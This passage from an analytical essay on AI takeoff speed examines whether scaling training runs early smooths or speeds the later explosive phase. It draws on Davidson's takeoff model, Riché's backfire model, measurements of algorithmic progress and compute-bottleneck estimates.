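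But that leaves out automation. The simulations suggest that AI's own research speeds up takeoff about 2.5 times. If everything other than the share therefore adds 1 OOM a year during takeoff instead of 0.4, the sudden takeoff lasts eight months and the smoother one two years. Early scaling still starts takeoff five years earlier, but it lengthens takeoff by only 16 months, so AGI arrives three years and eight months sooner and *r* falls to 0.27.

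The last section's rule, that *r* equals the fraction of the room developers would have used during takeoff, depended on background growth being the same before and during takeoff. When automation speeds up growth, starting takeoff early also means AI starts helping with research early. The adjustment here is crude, because the speedup is small at the start of takeoff and large at the end, but it probably gets the direction right. It doesn't yet include any effect of early scaling on investment.

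The Monte Carlo results do not settle the question, although they seem to contradict Altman's claim that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely. In these results, shorter timelines go with faster takeoffs. For example, when Epoch AI repeated the analysis with a median training requirement about 5 OOMs lower, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

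But those runs differ in how hard AGI is to build, so comparing them can't show what extra spending would do. In this model, when AGI is easy to build, the gap is also small, because it can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI.

Another result from the model seems to support Altman. If the difficulty of AGI stays fixed at 10^36 operations, a wider gap makes takeoff slower and AGI come sooner. With a gap of 2 OOMs, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks only once developers reach 10^34 operations. With a gap of 4, it reaches that level at 10^32, so it has longer to help with the research. Davidson describes this as quantifying the tradeoff between takeoff speed and timelines. However, the size of the gap depends on which tasks are hard for AI, so developers can't widen it by buying more chips.

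The two results have opposite signs because one comes from varying the difficulty and the other from varying the gap, and neither test varies spending. A proper test would hold the difficulty and the gap fixed and change only how much developers spend before takeoff. Riché, discussed in the next section, ran a test of this kind in the online version.

Even that test would miss part of how much scaling now brings takeoff forward, because investment in the model follows fixed rules. Once AI could automate 6% of tasks, spending starts to rise at preset rates. Extra scaling can trigger this wake-up sooner by making AI more capable earlier, which also brings forward the faster growth in chips and research. But the model doesn't include companies that respond to a rival's training run by building a larger one, or investors who pull out after a disappointing product. Davidson calls its assumptions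 about investment "hacky". If one developer's spending leads others to spend more, scaling now could bring takeoff forward considerably more than the test would show.

Davidson also checked which inputs matter most for takeoff speed, by moving each between a low and a high value while holding the others fixed. The first seven were, in order:

1. the compute needed to train AGI
2. the size of the gap
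3. how much doubling the research effort speeds up progress
4. the returns to research on algorithms
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how badly the remaining human tasks hold up research
7. how far longer thinking can replace a larger training run

This list omits the room left to raise the share, which affects takeoff partly through the first item, because if AGI is easy to develop, it would arrive while the share was still low. Developers have little control over any of the seven. If the fourth is high enough, software could drive a fast takeoff regardless of spending. When each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of algorithms, AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips can improve themselves faster and faster. Davidson's starting value of 1.25 is just above that threshold, but it may well fall below it before AGI arrives.

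### The model with later data

A later re-run of the model with figures from 2024 gave much earlier dates. Each year, physical computation in leading systems was growing four- to fivefold and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient. Effective compute was therefore growing about 12-fold a year (about 1.1 OOMs), compared with 2.5-fold (0.4 OOMs) in the original.

The re-run also lowered the compute required for AGI from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. This followed from assuming that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, while keeping the original gap of 6 orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation. The online version had originally given full automation in about 2040. Faster growth alone moved this to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. Other assumptions gave dates from 2026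 to 2035, with an average of about 2030.

The first change is based on measured trends. The second accounts for a large part of the change in the forecast, but it is more doubtful because nobody has a good way to tell whether an AI system can do 1% of research tasks or 10%.

In the central scenario, progress towards AGI is fairly gradual. AI could do 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, half of them a year later and all of them during 2028. Effective compute in the largest run grows by about 5 OOMs between 2022 and 2028. It then grows by about 10 OOMs in the two years around full automation, with roughly three-quarters of that in the year after. More efficient algorithms supply 6 to 7 of those OOMs and better chips about 4. Almost none of the growth comes from using a larger share of the world's chips, so raising that share as far as possible today would do little to slow the period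 just after AGI, which Altman wrote about.

Faster background growth also makes the trade smaller in years. At 1.1 OOMs a year, an extra OOM of scaling brings later milestones forward by about eleven months instead of two and a half years. If takeoff shortens in proportion, the ratio between the two effects needn't change, but both may be too small for governments to notice or use.

By late 2026, the original model appeared to have underestimated how fast inputs would grow. Its central run had AGI arriving in 2044 after a five-year takeoff, and it assumed that effective compute would grow much more slowly than it already was by 2024. The re-run's most aggressive scenario was too fast, since it had AI automating every task by the end of 2026. The re-run's central scenario is harder to judge. Davidson warned in the *Takeoff speeds report* that the share of tasks AI could perform mostly can't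 be measured directly, so there is no simple test of whether AI has reached 20% of tasks.

A smaller and more recent model also gives a date much closer to the re-run's than to the original's. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Most of its sample runs reach 99% automation of AI research in the early to mid 2030s. That endpoint covers only AI research, so full automation of cognitive work could come later.

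Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 measures of AI's effect on growth and production, and reports no decisive evidence of a takeoff so far. This is weak evidence against the forecasts, because they concern what AI could do, and Davidson expected AI's effect on the economy to lag behind its abilities in most cases.

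## A model in which early spending makes the later peak faster

A small model by Maxime Riché varies spending itself, unlike the two results from Davidson's simulation. Riché had thought that investing early might soften takeoff and built the model after someone asked why. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023), Riché instead concluded that more spending before takeoff would probably make its fastest part faster.

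Riché uses "takeoff" for a later period than Davidson does. It starts once AI can automate roughly 90% of cognitive work, which is close to the end of Davidson's takeoff. Below, "explosive phase" refers to Riché's period. Riché measures only the maximum speed of this phase, and focuses on it because most of the danger probably occurs then and because the plan to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe depends on it.

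### The fixed threshold

Capability in the model is the same product of three factors as effective compute, counted in OOMs:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

The explosive phase starts when this sum reaches 36, which corresponds to Davidson's 10^36 operations. Each factor has a fixed pool of possible progress, and the phase ends when all three pools are empty.

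The explosive phase starts at a fixed total, so a developer that reaches it by spending more has made less progress in chips and algorithms. More of that progress then remains when the explosive phase begins, and AI researchers can make it very quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the pools hold 4 OOMs of spending, 8 of chip progress and 12 of algorithmic progress, and that the explosive phase starts after developers have used 12 of the 24.

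| Room left when the explosive phase starts | Spending | Chips | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra scaling | 2 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
| With extra scaling | 1 OOM | 4.5 OOMs | 6.5 OOMs | 12 OOMs |

Extra scaling changes which kinds of progress remain, but the total stays at 12. The peak speed therefore depends on how quickly developers can use each pool:

peak speed = sum over the three pools of (OOMs left × fraction used per year)

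Moving one OOM from the spending pool to the algorithm pool raises the peak if algorithms can improve faster than spending can grow, and lowers it if spending can grow faster. Riché and people who favor early scaling disagree mostly about which of the two can grow faster.

Riché assumes that algorithms improve much faster than spending grows. Before the explosive phase, developers use 3.7% of what remains in each pool every year. Riché chose this rate so that the phase would start around 2040, as in Davidson's best-guess run. When the phase starts, the basic rate rises a hundredfold, and the model then divides it by a delay for each pool. The delay for spending is 10 months, although Riché also gives 15 months as the time to build a new supercomputer. Developers therefore use about 37% of the remaining spending room per year during the explosive phase. Even if all 4 OOMs of that room were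 left, spending would add only about 1.5 OOMs a year to the peak, which is 25.5 OOMs a year in the baseline.

So using up the room for more spending early can't smooth the peak much in Riché's model. Davidson allows for a much larger late burst of spending. The single buyer in the previous section, who enlarged the biggest run a hundredfold within a year, would add 2 OOMs from spending alone, which is more than Riché's model allows even if none of the pool has been used.

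Some evidence supports Riché. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to commit everything to a sudden expansion, because the returns are very uncertain and the costs enormous. Hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least $10 trillion. But much of the uncertainty about returns would disappear once AI could do 90% of cognitive work. After that, the main limit on a burst of spending would be how many chips exist and how quickly a developer could connect them.

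### More copies from a larger training run

The second mechanism is the hardware overhang in running copies of the model. Once training ends, the training cluster can run these copies as AI researchers. Riché calls the number it can run the "training/inference asymmetry", where inference means running a trained model. A larger training run needs a larger cluster, so more AI researchers can start work on the first day of the explosive phase.

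Riché makes two square-root assumptions about how much this matters. Suppose a developer spends a hundred times as much on a training run of the same length. Under standard scaling laws, it would train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. The cluster must be a hundred times as powerful, but each copy of the model takes ten times as much compute to run, so the cluster runs ten times as many copies. The number of copies therefore grows with the square root of spending.

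The other square root accounts for diminishing returns to research. Copies of the same system tend to have the same ideas, so a hundred times as many copies produce only ten times as much research. Riché considers this a small penalty, appropriate for a time when many easy improvements remain. Together, the two assumptions make the speed of algorithmic progress grow with the fourth root of spending, so a run that costs 10,000 times as much makes algorithms improve ten times as fast.

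Riché then compared the baseline with a scenario in which developers use up the spending room three times as fast before the explosive phase:

| Version of the model | Peak growth, baseline | Peak growth, spending room used three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold only | 25.5 OOMs a year | 28 OOMs a year |
| Fixed threshold and more copies | 24 OOMs a year | 52 OOMs a year |

The fixed threshold alone raises the peak by about a tenth, and combining it with more copies more than doubles the peak. Inverting the fourth root implies that the run that starts the explosive phase costs roughly 15 times as much as in the baseline, or 1.2 orders of magnitude more.

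Riché says the relative increases matter more than the absolute numbers, which are illustrative. At 24 OOMs a year, effective compute grows tenfold every 15 days, and at 52 it does so every week. Davidson's median rates for one year before full automation add up to only about 2.5 OOMs a year. Riché concedes that slowing the peak a little may achieve nothing if the peak would still be much too fast. For example, a safety team that needs three months to test a new system would be in serious trouble at either speed.

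### When spending would have reached its limit anyway

The result changes if timelines are long. Developers would then have good commercial reasons to push spending to its limit before the explosive phase, whether or not they scale early. If they scale now, spending grows more slowly later, and the largest run at the start of the phase costs the same as if they had waited. They also have the same room left in each pool and can run the same number of copies, so the peak is just as fast.

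Riché assumes here that extra spending on training doesn't speed up research on chips and algorithms. On that assumption, the explosive phase still starts on the same date, and researchers have longer to study more capable systems before then. If the spending speeds up both kinds of research equally, the phase starts sooner, but its peak is the same.

This matches the arithmetic model of one spare OOM, in which the clawback ratio *r* equalled *f*, the fraction of that OOM that developers would have used before AGI anyway. If the arrival of AGI in that model marks the start of the explosive phase, developers who scale early have used the whole spare OOM by then. Without early scaling, they have used only *f* of it, and chips, algorithms and ordinary budget growth have supplied the other 1 − *f*. So early scaling leaves 1 − *f* OOMs more of that other progress still to be made when the explosive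 phase starts.

Both effects therefore depend on *f*. If *f* is one, early scaling lengthens the approach to AGI and does not change the later peak. If *f* is zero, early scaling brings AGI forward without lengthening the approach, and also makes the later peak faster.

Altman could still be right that a slower takeoff is more likely with short timelines. Riché thinks short timelines might well bring slower takeoffs, because AGI that needs a smaller training run arrives with fewer copies ready to work. This is a reason to be more hopeful if timelines turn out to be short, but Riché explicitly does not treat it as a reason to shorten them. Shortening them by spending more makes the largest run bigger, which increases the number of copies.

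### The check in Davidson's simulation

Riché also tested higher investment in the online version of Davidson's model. Two inputs set how fast the share of world output spent on AI chips grows, one before the wake-up and one after. When Riché raised both together, keeping them equal, the maximum takeoff speed also rose. Riché took this as a sign that Davidson's model plausibly supports the same conclusion, though "clearly not enough" to show that the smaller model is correct.

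This check is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it did not isolate early spending. Raising the second input makes spending grow faster after the wake-up, including during takeoff, which adds to growth directly. Both inputs concern the world's total spending on chips, but in Davidson's model a sudden jump would come mostly from raising the share of those chips that one training run uses, and Riché did not vary that share. The check is therefore better evidence about the effect of building extra chips than about the effect of using existing ones sooner.

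### Is there a fixed starting point?

In Riché's model, AI does nothing to speed up research below the threshold, and above it the basic rate of progress is a hundred times higher. Automation would probably be more gradual. Davidson guesses that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would already make AI research about 1.3 times as fast on conservative assumptions and 1.8 times as fast on somewhat aggressive ones. AI-assisted research would then use up part of the algorithm pool well before the 90% mark, and the peak would be lower than in Riché's model. With a fixed total, more spending would still leave less of the other progress done, so a gradual start mostly changes the size of the effect.

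A more serious doubt is whether money can replace algorithmic progress at all. In the sum of logs, a tenfold larger budget and a tenfold better algorithm are interchangeable. But automating research might require a specific advance, such as a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, that no amount of extra compute can replace. The explosive phase then couldn't start until somebody made that advance, so extra spending would bring it forward very little and leave hardly any more algorithmic progress to be made after it starts.

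The threshold also depends on how much computation developers are willing to use for each copy. They can get more out of a weaker model by running it many times and combining the results, a technique known as scaffolding. Riché compares 10,000 AI researchers appearing at once in 2030 with ten appearing in 2029, each costing a thousand times as much to run. The earlier arrival might be safer, because so few copies could do little to speed up research at first. Riché therefore thinks work on large scaffolds could slow the explosive phase, even though it makes AI more capable sooner.

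### Is the spending pool fixed?

A commenter on Riché's post argued that the model underestimates the benefit of spending early because its spending pool never grows. The limit on the largest run depends on the world's supply of AI chips, and global spending on producing them was doubling every couple of years. Developers who reach the explosive phase sooner give the pool less time to grow. Riché had already noted in a footnote that the model ignored growth of the pool with the world economy, and he replied that the point was interesting and the model might be easy to correct.

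The correction would be small if it affected only the spending pool. A pool that doubles every two years grows by about 0.15 OOM a year, so it would be about 0.4 OOM smaller if the explosive phase started two and a half years sooner. At Riché's rates, that would lower the peak by less than 0.2 OOM a year, compared with the 2.5 that the fixed threshold adds. The correction would matter much more if a single buyer could use most of the spending room within months.

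But a growing supply of chips also affects how many copies developers can run. Riché counts only the copies that fit on the training cluster, which early spending makes larger. In an emergency or a race, developers might run AI researchers on every chip they could rent or buy. Two and a half years of growth at that rate multiplies the supply by about 2.4, so an explosive phase that started that much sooner would have about 42% as many chips available. If research speed scales with the square root of the number of copies, as Riché assumes, algorithms would then improve about a third more slowly.

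This could offset much of the second mechanism, but only if developers scale early by using existing chips. If they instead pay for chips that nobody would otherwise have made, the supply at the start of the explosive phase could be at least as large as before. The growing pool is therefore a much stronger argument for using more of today's chips in training runs than for building more chip factories.

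### How much research do extra copies produce?

The jump from 24 to 52 OOMs a year depends mostly on the copies, and Riché warns that the model may greatly overestimate their effect. One reason is that developers are likely to use more computation for each copy, for example through scaffolding, which leaves fewer copies on the same cluster.

Diminishing returns could also be steeper than a square root. Davidson notes that doubling research talent less than doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate work and some steps have to happen in order. Bottlenecks make this worse when AI can't yet do every task. If a hundredfold increase in copies multiplied research by about three instead of ten, and the baseline stayed at 24, the peak in the high-spending scenario would be about 37 OOMs a year.

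The formula also takes the fourth root of money when it should use computation, which is what runs the copies. An explosive phase that starts sooner runs on older chips. If half of the 1.2 OOMs of extra spending replaces progress in chips, the cluster is only about four times as powerful as in the baseline, instead of 15 times. This change alone also gives a peak of about 37. Combined with the steeper diminishing returns, it gives about 31, so early spending still raises the peak, but by less than a third instead of more than doubling it.

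Not every cluster that trains a very large model can run it efficiently. Nesov wrote in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that running flagship models with trillions of parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) takes a lot of fast memory in each tightly connected group of chips. Nesov judged that Nvidia's systems were about a year behind on this kind of memory, and expected them to stay behind until 2028 or 2029 for models ten times that size. If the largest runs produce models that their own clusters can't run efficiently, the number of copies grows more slowly than the square root of spending.

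### Does spending leave algorithms alone?

In the high-spending scenario, developers use up the spending room three times as fast while chips and algorithms improve at their old rates. Riché's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that faster spending doesn't speed up the other two. This assumption also explains the post's warning about pauses, since stopping work on algorithms while spending continues creates the same imbalance as raising spending. By the same logic, a limit on the size of training runs that didn't restrict algorithm research would make the explosive phase slower, provided that developers couldn't quickly catch up once the limit ended.

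Riché argues that most researchers who share their models openly can't afford large training runs, so they work on getting more out of the computation they have. This work may bring AGI closer, but it also uses up algorithmic progress that AI researchers would otherwise make very quickly in the explosive phase. Riché suspects that this makes a strong open-source community better for safety than it would seem from its effects on misuse and timelines alone. The model supports shortening timelines only in ways that use up relatively more of the algorithm pool without adding to the number of copies.

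Spending on training might do some of this too. Larger clusters let researchers run more experiments, and the revenue from better models pays for more researchers. Suppose extra investment led developers to use all three pools three times as fast. They would reach the threshold in a third of the time, after using the same amount of each pool as in the baseline. The largest run would cost the same and could supply the same number of copies, so the peak would be unchanged. If algorithmic progress sped up by more than spending did, the peak would fall.

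## Measurements of how far algorithmic progress depends on compute

Riché's warning depends on the assumption that extra spending doesn't speed up algorithmic progress. But it could, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs, researchers need compute to test their ideas, and successful models bring in money that pays for more research.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

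Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Measuring it this way across hundreds of language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly three times as efficient each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions that produced this gain.

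They first took a small modern language model, swapped its components for older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the tested changes since 2012 made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying their separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at different sizes. They trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, with up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to the compute of large runs in 2023 and split the total gain as follows:

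| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The first two changes help more in larger runs, and they account for 88% of the total gain in OOMs. That share overstates how much of the gain depended on scaling, because Transformers were better in small runs too. For a run of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at perhaps 20-fold. The increase from 20-fold to 3,360-fold is 2.2 of the 3.5 OOMs, so a little over 60% of the reconstructed gain needed larger runs. Compute differs by about six OOMs between those two points, so each OOM of scaling came with roughly 0.36 OOM of extra efficiency.

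This figure is probably too high for scaling today because its baseline is the LSTM. By 2020, the baseline year for Davidson's measure of effective compute, leading developers already used Transformers. Against that baseline, making a Transformer larger counts as more compute and adds little to algorithmic efficiency. The figure could still be about right if developers have since found other methods that work better at scale. Reinforcement learning may be one such method.

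The extrapolation is also very long. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude below the large runs of 2023. Ho also doubts that scale explains everything, because AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better training data seems a more likely cause of that improvement. Ho's best guess is that all software progress, including better data and methods applied after the main training run, cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for developers catching up with a level that others have already reached.

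Software has also improved substantially without scaling. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares the cost of training GPT-2 and nanochat, which perform equally well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73. Cheaper hardware explains roughly 6-fold of this 600-fold saving. Byrnes guesses that the remaining 100-fold came from better data (8×), better learning algorithms (5×) and code better suited to the hardware (2.5×). This 100-fold saving works out to about 1.9× a year at fixed performance. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found about 1.6× a year with the data and model size held fixed.

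Some of the improvement in small models depends on large ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model then needs much less compute, but only because somebody has already trained the large one.

If algorithms did depend on scale completely, a software-driven takeoff would soon run out of room. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute:

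capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better algorithms raise capability until *A* reaches *T*. Capability then stays at *T*² until someone adds compute, no matter how many AI researchers are working.

Cunningham and colleagues also say the real limit may be looser, because researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs only because runs kept getting larger. With a fixed amount of compute, they would look for different ones. However, Davidson lowered an estimate of the returns to software research because each increase in hardware let past researchers find easy improvements that nobody had been able to look for before. AI researchers working with fixed hardware won't have that advantage.

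### Compute for experiments and money for research

The compute needed to discover an algorithm can be small. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute, often because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently.

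For the others, the compute used in development grew about 2.5-fold a year. Even so, about half of the 36 could have been developed under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which may well use most of the compute. Someone who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has described many ideas that looked good in small runs but stopped working in large ones. Developers' use of compute also suggests that they consider experiments important. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

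The link through money is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that revenue at leading laboratories has roughly tripled each year while staff has grown two- to threefold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But most of the money laboratories spend has come from investors rather than customers, and nobody has measured how much of that money a larger training run brings in.

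In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort (staff and experiments) and algorithmic efficiency have each tripled every year. On those assumptions, ten times as much cumulative research would make algorithms about ten times as efficient. A developer that expands its whole research program tenfold might therefore eventually gain an order of magnitude in algorithmic efficiency. If it spent the money on one giant training run instead, it would gain only whatever extra efficiency comes with scale. The calibration probably exaggerates the effect of research, because some of the gains it attributes to research may have come from scaling.

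### Would limited compute stop a software takeoff?

Even if plenty of algorithmic progress remains when AGI arrives, AI researchers may not be able to make it quickly without more compute for experiments. Economists often describe this kind of bottleneck with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

speed of progress = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labor, human or AI. Both are set to 1 today, so the speed is also 1. The weight on compute is *α*, and *ρ* measures how easily labor can replace compute. Some sources report the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), instead of *ρ*.

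If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labor grows, so the speed can never exceed *α*^(1/*ρ*) × *K*. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson sets *α* to one half and *ρ* to −0.2, which limits the speed to 2^5, or 32, times today's, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

Epoch AI had argued for a much tighter limit. There was no good estimate of *ρ* for AI research, so it looked at other industries. A study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labor and capital, which means a *ρ* of about −0.4. Epoch AI thought this would end a software-driven takeoff before efficiency had improved tenfold. By Davidson's calculation, a *ρ* of −0.4 limits the speed of progress to about six times today's.

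Davidson doubts that manufacturing studies are a good guide to AI research, because they measure the effect of having more workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. They could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, and use better algorithms to fit more experiments onto the same chips. Davidson also finds it implausible that the limit is below ten times today's speed, and thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

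A skeptic could reply that algorithmic progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which better algorithms don't increase. Davidson answers that this number has fallen sharply over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. His argument is good if measured progress came from new ideas, but weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because growth in training compute could have kept the measured rate high while the discovery of new ideas slowed.

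Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The companies shifted towards compute so strongly that the two appear to be good substitutes. But when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments the size of the largest training runs instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

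| *ρ* | *σ* | Highest speed with today's compute | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.58 | No limit | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024× | Middle of Davidson's likely range |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× | Low end of Davidson's likely range |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | About 6× | Manufacturing, used by Epoch AI |
| Very negative | About 0 | 1× | Whitfill and Wu, frontier-sized experiments |

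Neither of Whitfill and Wu's results deserves much weight. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, but if the true ratio has changed over time, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates of *σ* could be badly wrong.

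The limits in the table also depend heavily on *α*, which gets much less attention than *ρ*. With *ρ* at −0.2, the limit is about 6 if compute has a weight of 0.7 and about 400 if it has a weight of 0.3.

The value of *ρ* matters less early on, when research labor has grown less. With a hundred times as much labor and *α* at one half, progress would be about 4 times as fast as today if *ρ* is −0.4, 6 times as fast if it is −0.2, and 10 times as fast if it is zero. With 100,000 times as much labor, progress would be 20 times as fast as today if *ρ* is −0.2 and more than 300 times as fast if it is zero.

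*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a newer *σ* of 0.61, or a *ρ* of about −0.64, taken from an economic model by Epoch AI. This value describes how well the research tasks that AI can do make up for those it can't, which is not what the older values measure. The model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments.

Even without those limits, software progress accelerates on its own in only 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The central estimate is that each doubling of research effort brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the one doubling needed for acceleration. Tadepalli's main evidence is that models reaching a fixed score on a science test have needed less and less compute to run. Byrnes thinks most of that trend comes from distilling ever larger models. If a tenth of the measured efficiency gain depended on training larger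 models, the central estimate would fall below one.

Cunningham and colleagues also find that the feedback is currently too weak, though it seems to be getting stronger. They estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the feedback to be strong enough. Reports from Anthropic's engineers imply about 9%, which is probably an overestimate.

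The two sides of the compute dispute differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could add five orders of magnitude of effective compute in under a year. Ho expects compute to be a serious bottleneck, but still gives about a 15% chance of that much software progress in a year.

### Gains that arrived after the models

Some software improvements work on models that developers have already trained. The clearest recent example is reasoning models, which developers train further to work through problems at length before answering. According to an estimate cited in Epoch AI's review, early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this gain as comparable to that from the Transformer on at least some tests. The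 review also cites gains of 5- to 30-fold for individual improvements made after the main training run, a group that includes scaffolding.

This is fairly direct evidence of a software overhang. The underlying models could already have performed much better, but nobody had found out how to make them. A tenfold gain is about eleven months of progress at the 2024 rate, and developers could get it without a larger main training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training a smaller model. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, and reasoning models were the main cause.

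But software accounted for only part of the overhang. Reasoning and scaffolding take more compute for each answer, so some of the gain came from using more chips on each problem. The test results may also exaggerate the benefit for ordinary work, where answers are often harder to check.

Early scaling may make this overhang smaller or larger. Epoch AI's Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, larger models create new room for improvement that remains until somebody finds the right technique. Scaling up the main training run could then add to the software overhang, while work on reasoning and agents would use it up. This fits Christiano's view that underinvestment in agents stores up gains for later.

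### What this means for early scaling

Let *q* be the number of OOMs of algorithmic progress that come with one extra OOM of spending. Effective compute then rises by 1 + *q* OOMs. Suppose effective compute otherwise grows by 0.4 OOMs a year, half from chips and half from algorithms, and developers would never have used the extra OOM of spending before AGI. AGI then arrives (1 + *q*)/0.4 years sooner. The spending adds *q* OOMs of algorithmic progress, but the shorter time before AGI removes (1 + *q*)/2 OOMs of ordinary progress. The net change in algorithmic progress before AGI is (*q* − 1)/2 OOMs.

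| *q* | How much sooner AGI arrives | Algorithmic progress left at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as Riché assumes | 2.5 years | 0.5 OOM more |
| 0.36, the historical effect of scale | 3.4 years | 0.32 OOM more |
| 1, if all research grows with spending | 5 years | No change |
| 1.5 | 6.25 years | 0.25 OOM less |

Early scaling therefore uses up both hardware and software overhang only if *q* is above one, and in that case it brings AGI forward by more than five years. With a lower *q*, the spending leads to some software progress, but AGI still arrives with more software improvements left to find than it would have without early scaling. At the faster growth rate of 2024, the times shrink by almost two-thirds and the last column stays the same.

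Scaling early looks better if developers would otherwise have used the spare OOM in a late sprint. Algorithms that work better at scale would also make that sprint more powerful, so scaling early would prevent a bigger jump. The loss of time and the smoothing benefit then grow by the same factor, so the clawback ratio *r* is still *f*, the fraction of the spare OOM that developers would have used during takeoff anyway.

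Extra researchers and experiments are different, because a late sprint might end before their work produced results. In that case, early scaling would bring the start of takeoff forward by (1 + *q*)/0.4 years but lengthen takeoff by only *f*/0.4 years, so *r* = *f*/(1 + *q*). If *q* and *f* are both one, early scaling adds half a year to takeoff for each year it removes from the time before takeoff.

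The value of *ρ* determines how dangerous the leftover algorithmic progress is. If *ρ* is −0.4, AI researchers can use up that progress only about six times as fast as today's researchers could, and a late increase in compute is a more important cause of sudden growth. Putting a larger share of existing chips into training runs now would help to prevent that. Building more chips would partly undo the benefit, because the maximum speed of algorithmic progress rises in proportion to the compute available for experiments. Ten times as much compute would raise that maximum from about 6 to nearly 60 times today's speed.

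If *ρ* is close to zero or positive, AI researchers could make the remaining progress very quickly on existing chips, and early scaling would do little to slow them.

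## Newer models of how compute growth changes arrival dates

The most direct way to estimate how much earlier scaling now makes advanced AI arrive is to change the rate of compute growth in a model of AI progress and see how far the arrival dates move. Three recent models allow some version of this. Two of them rely on time horizons, a measure developed by the evaluation group METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly software work.

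### Compute growth and the length of tasks

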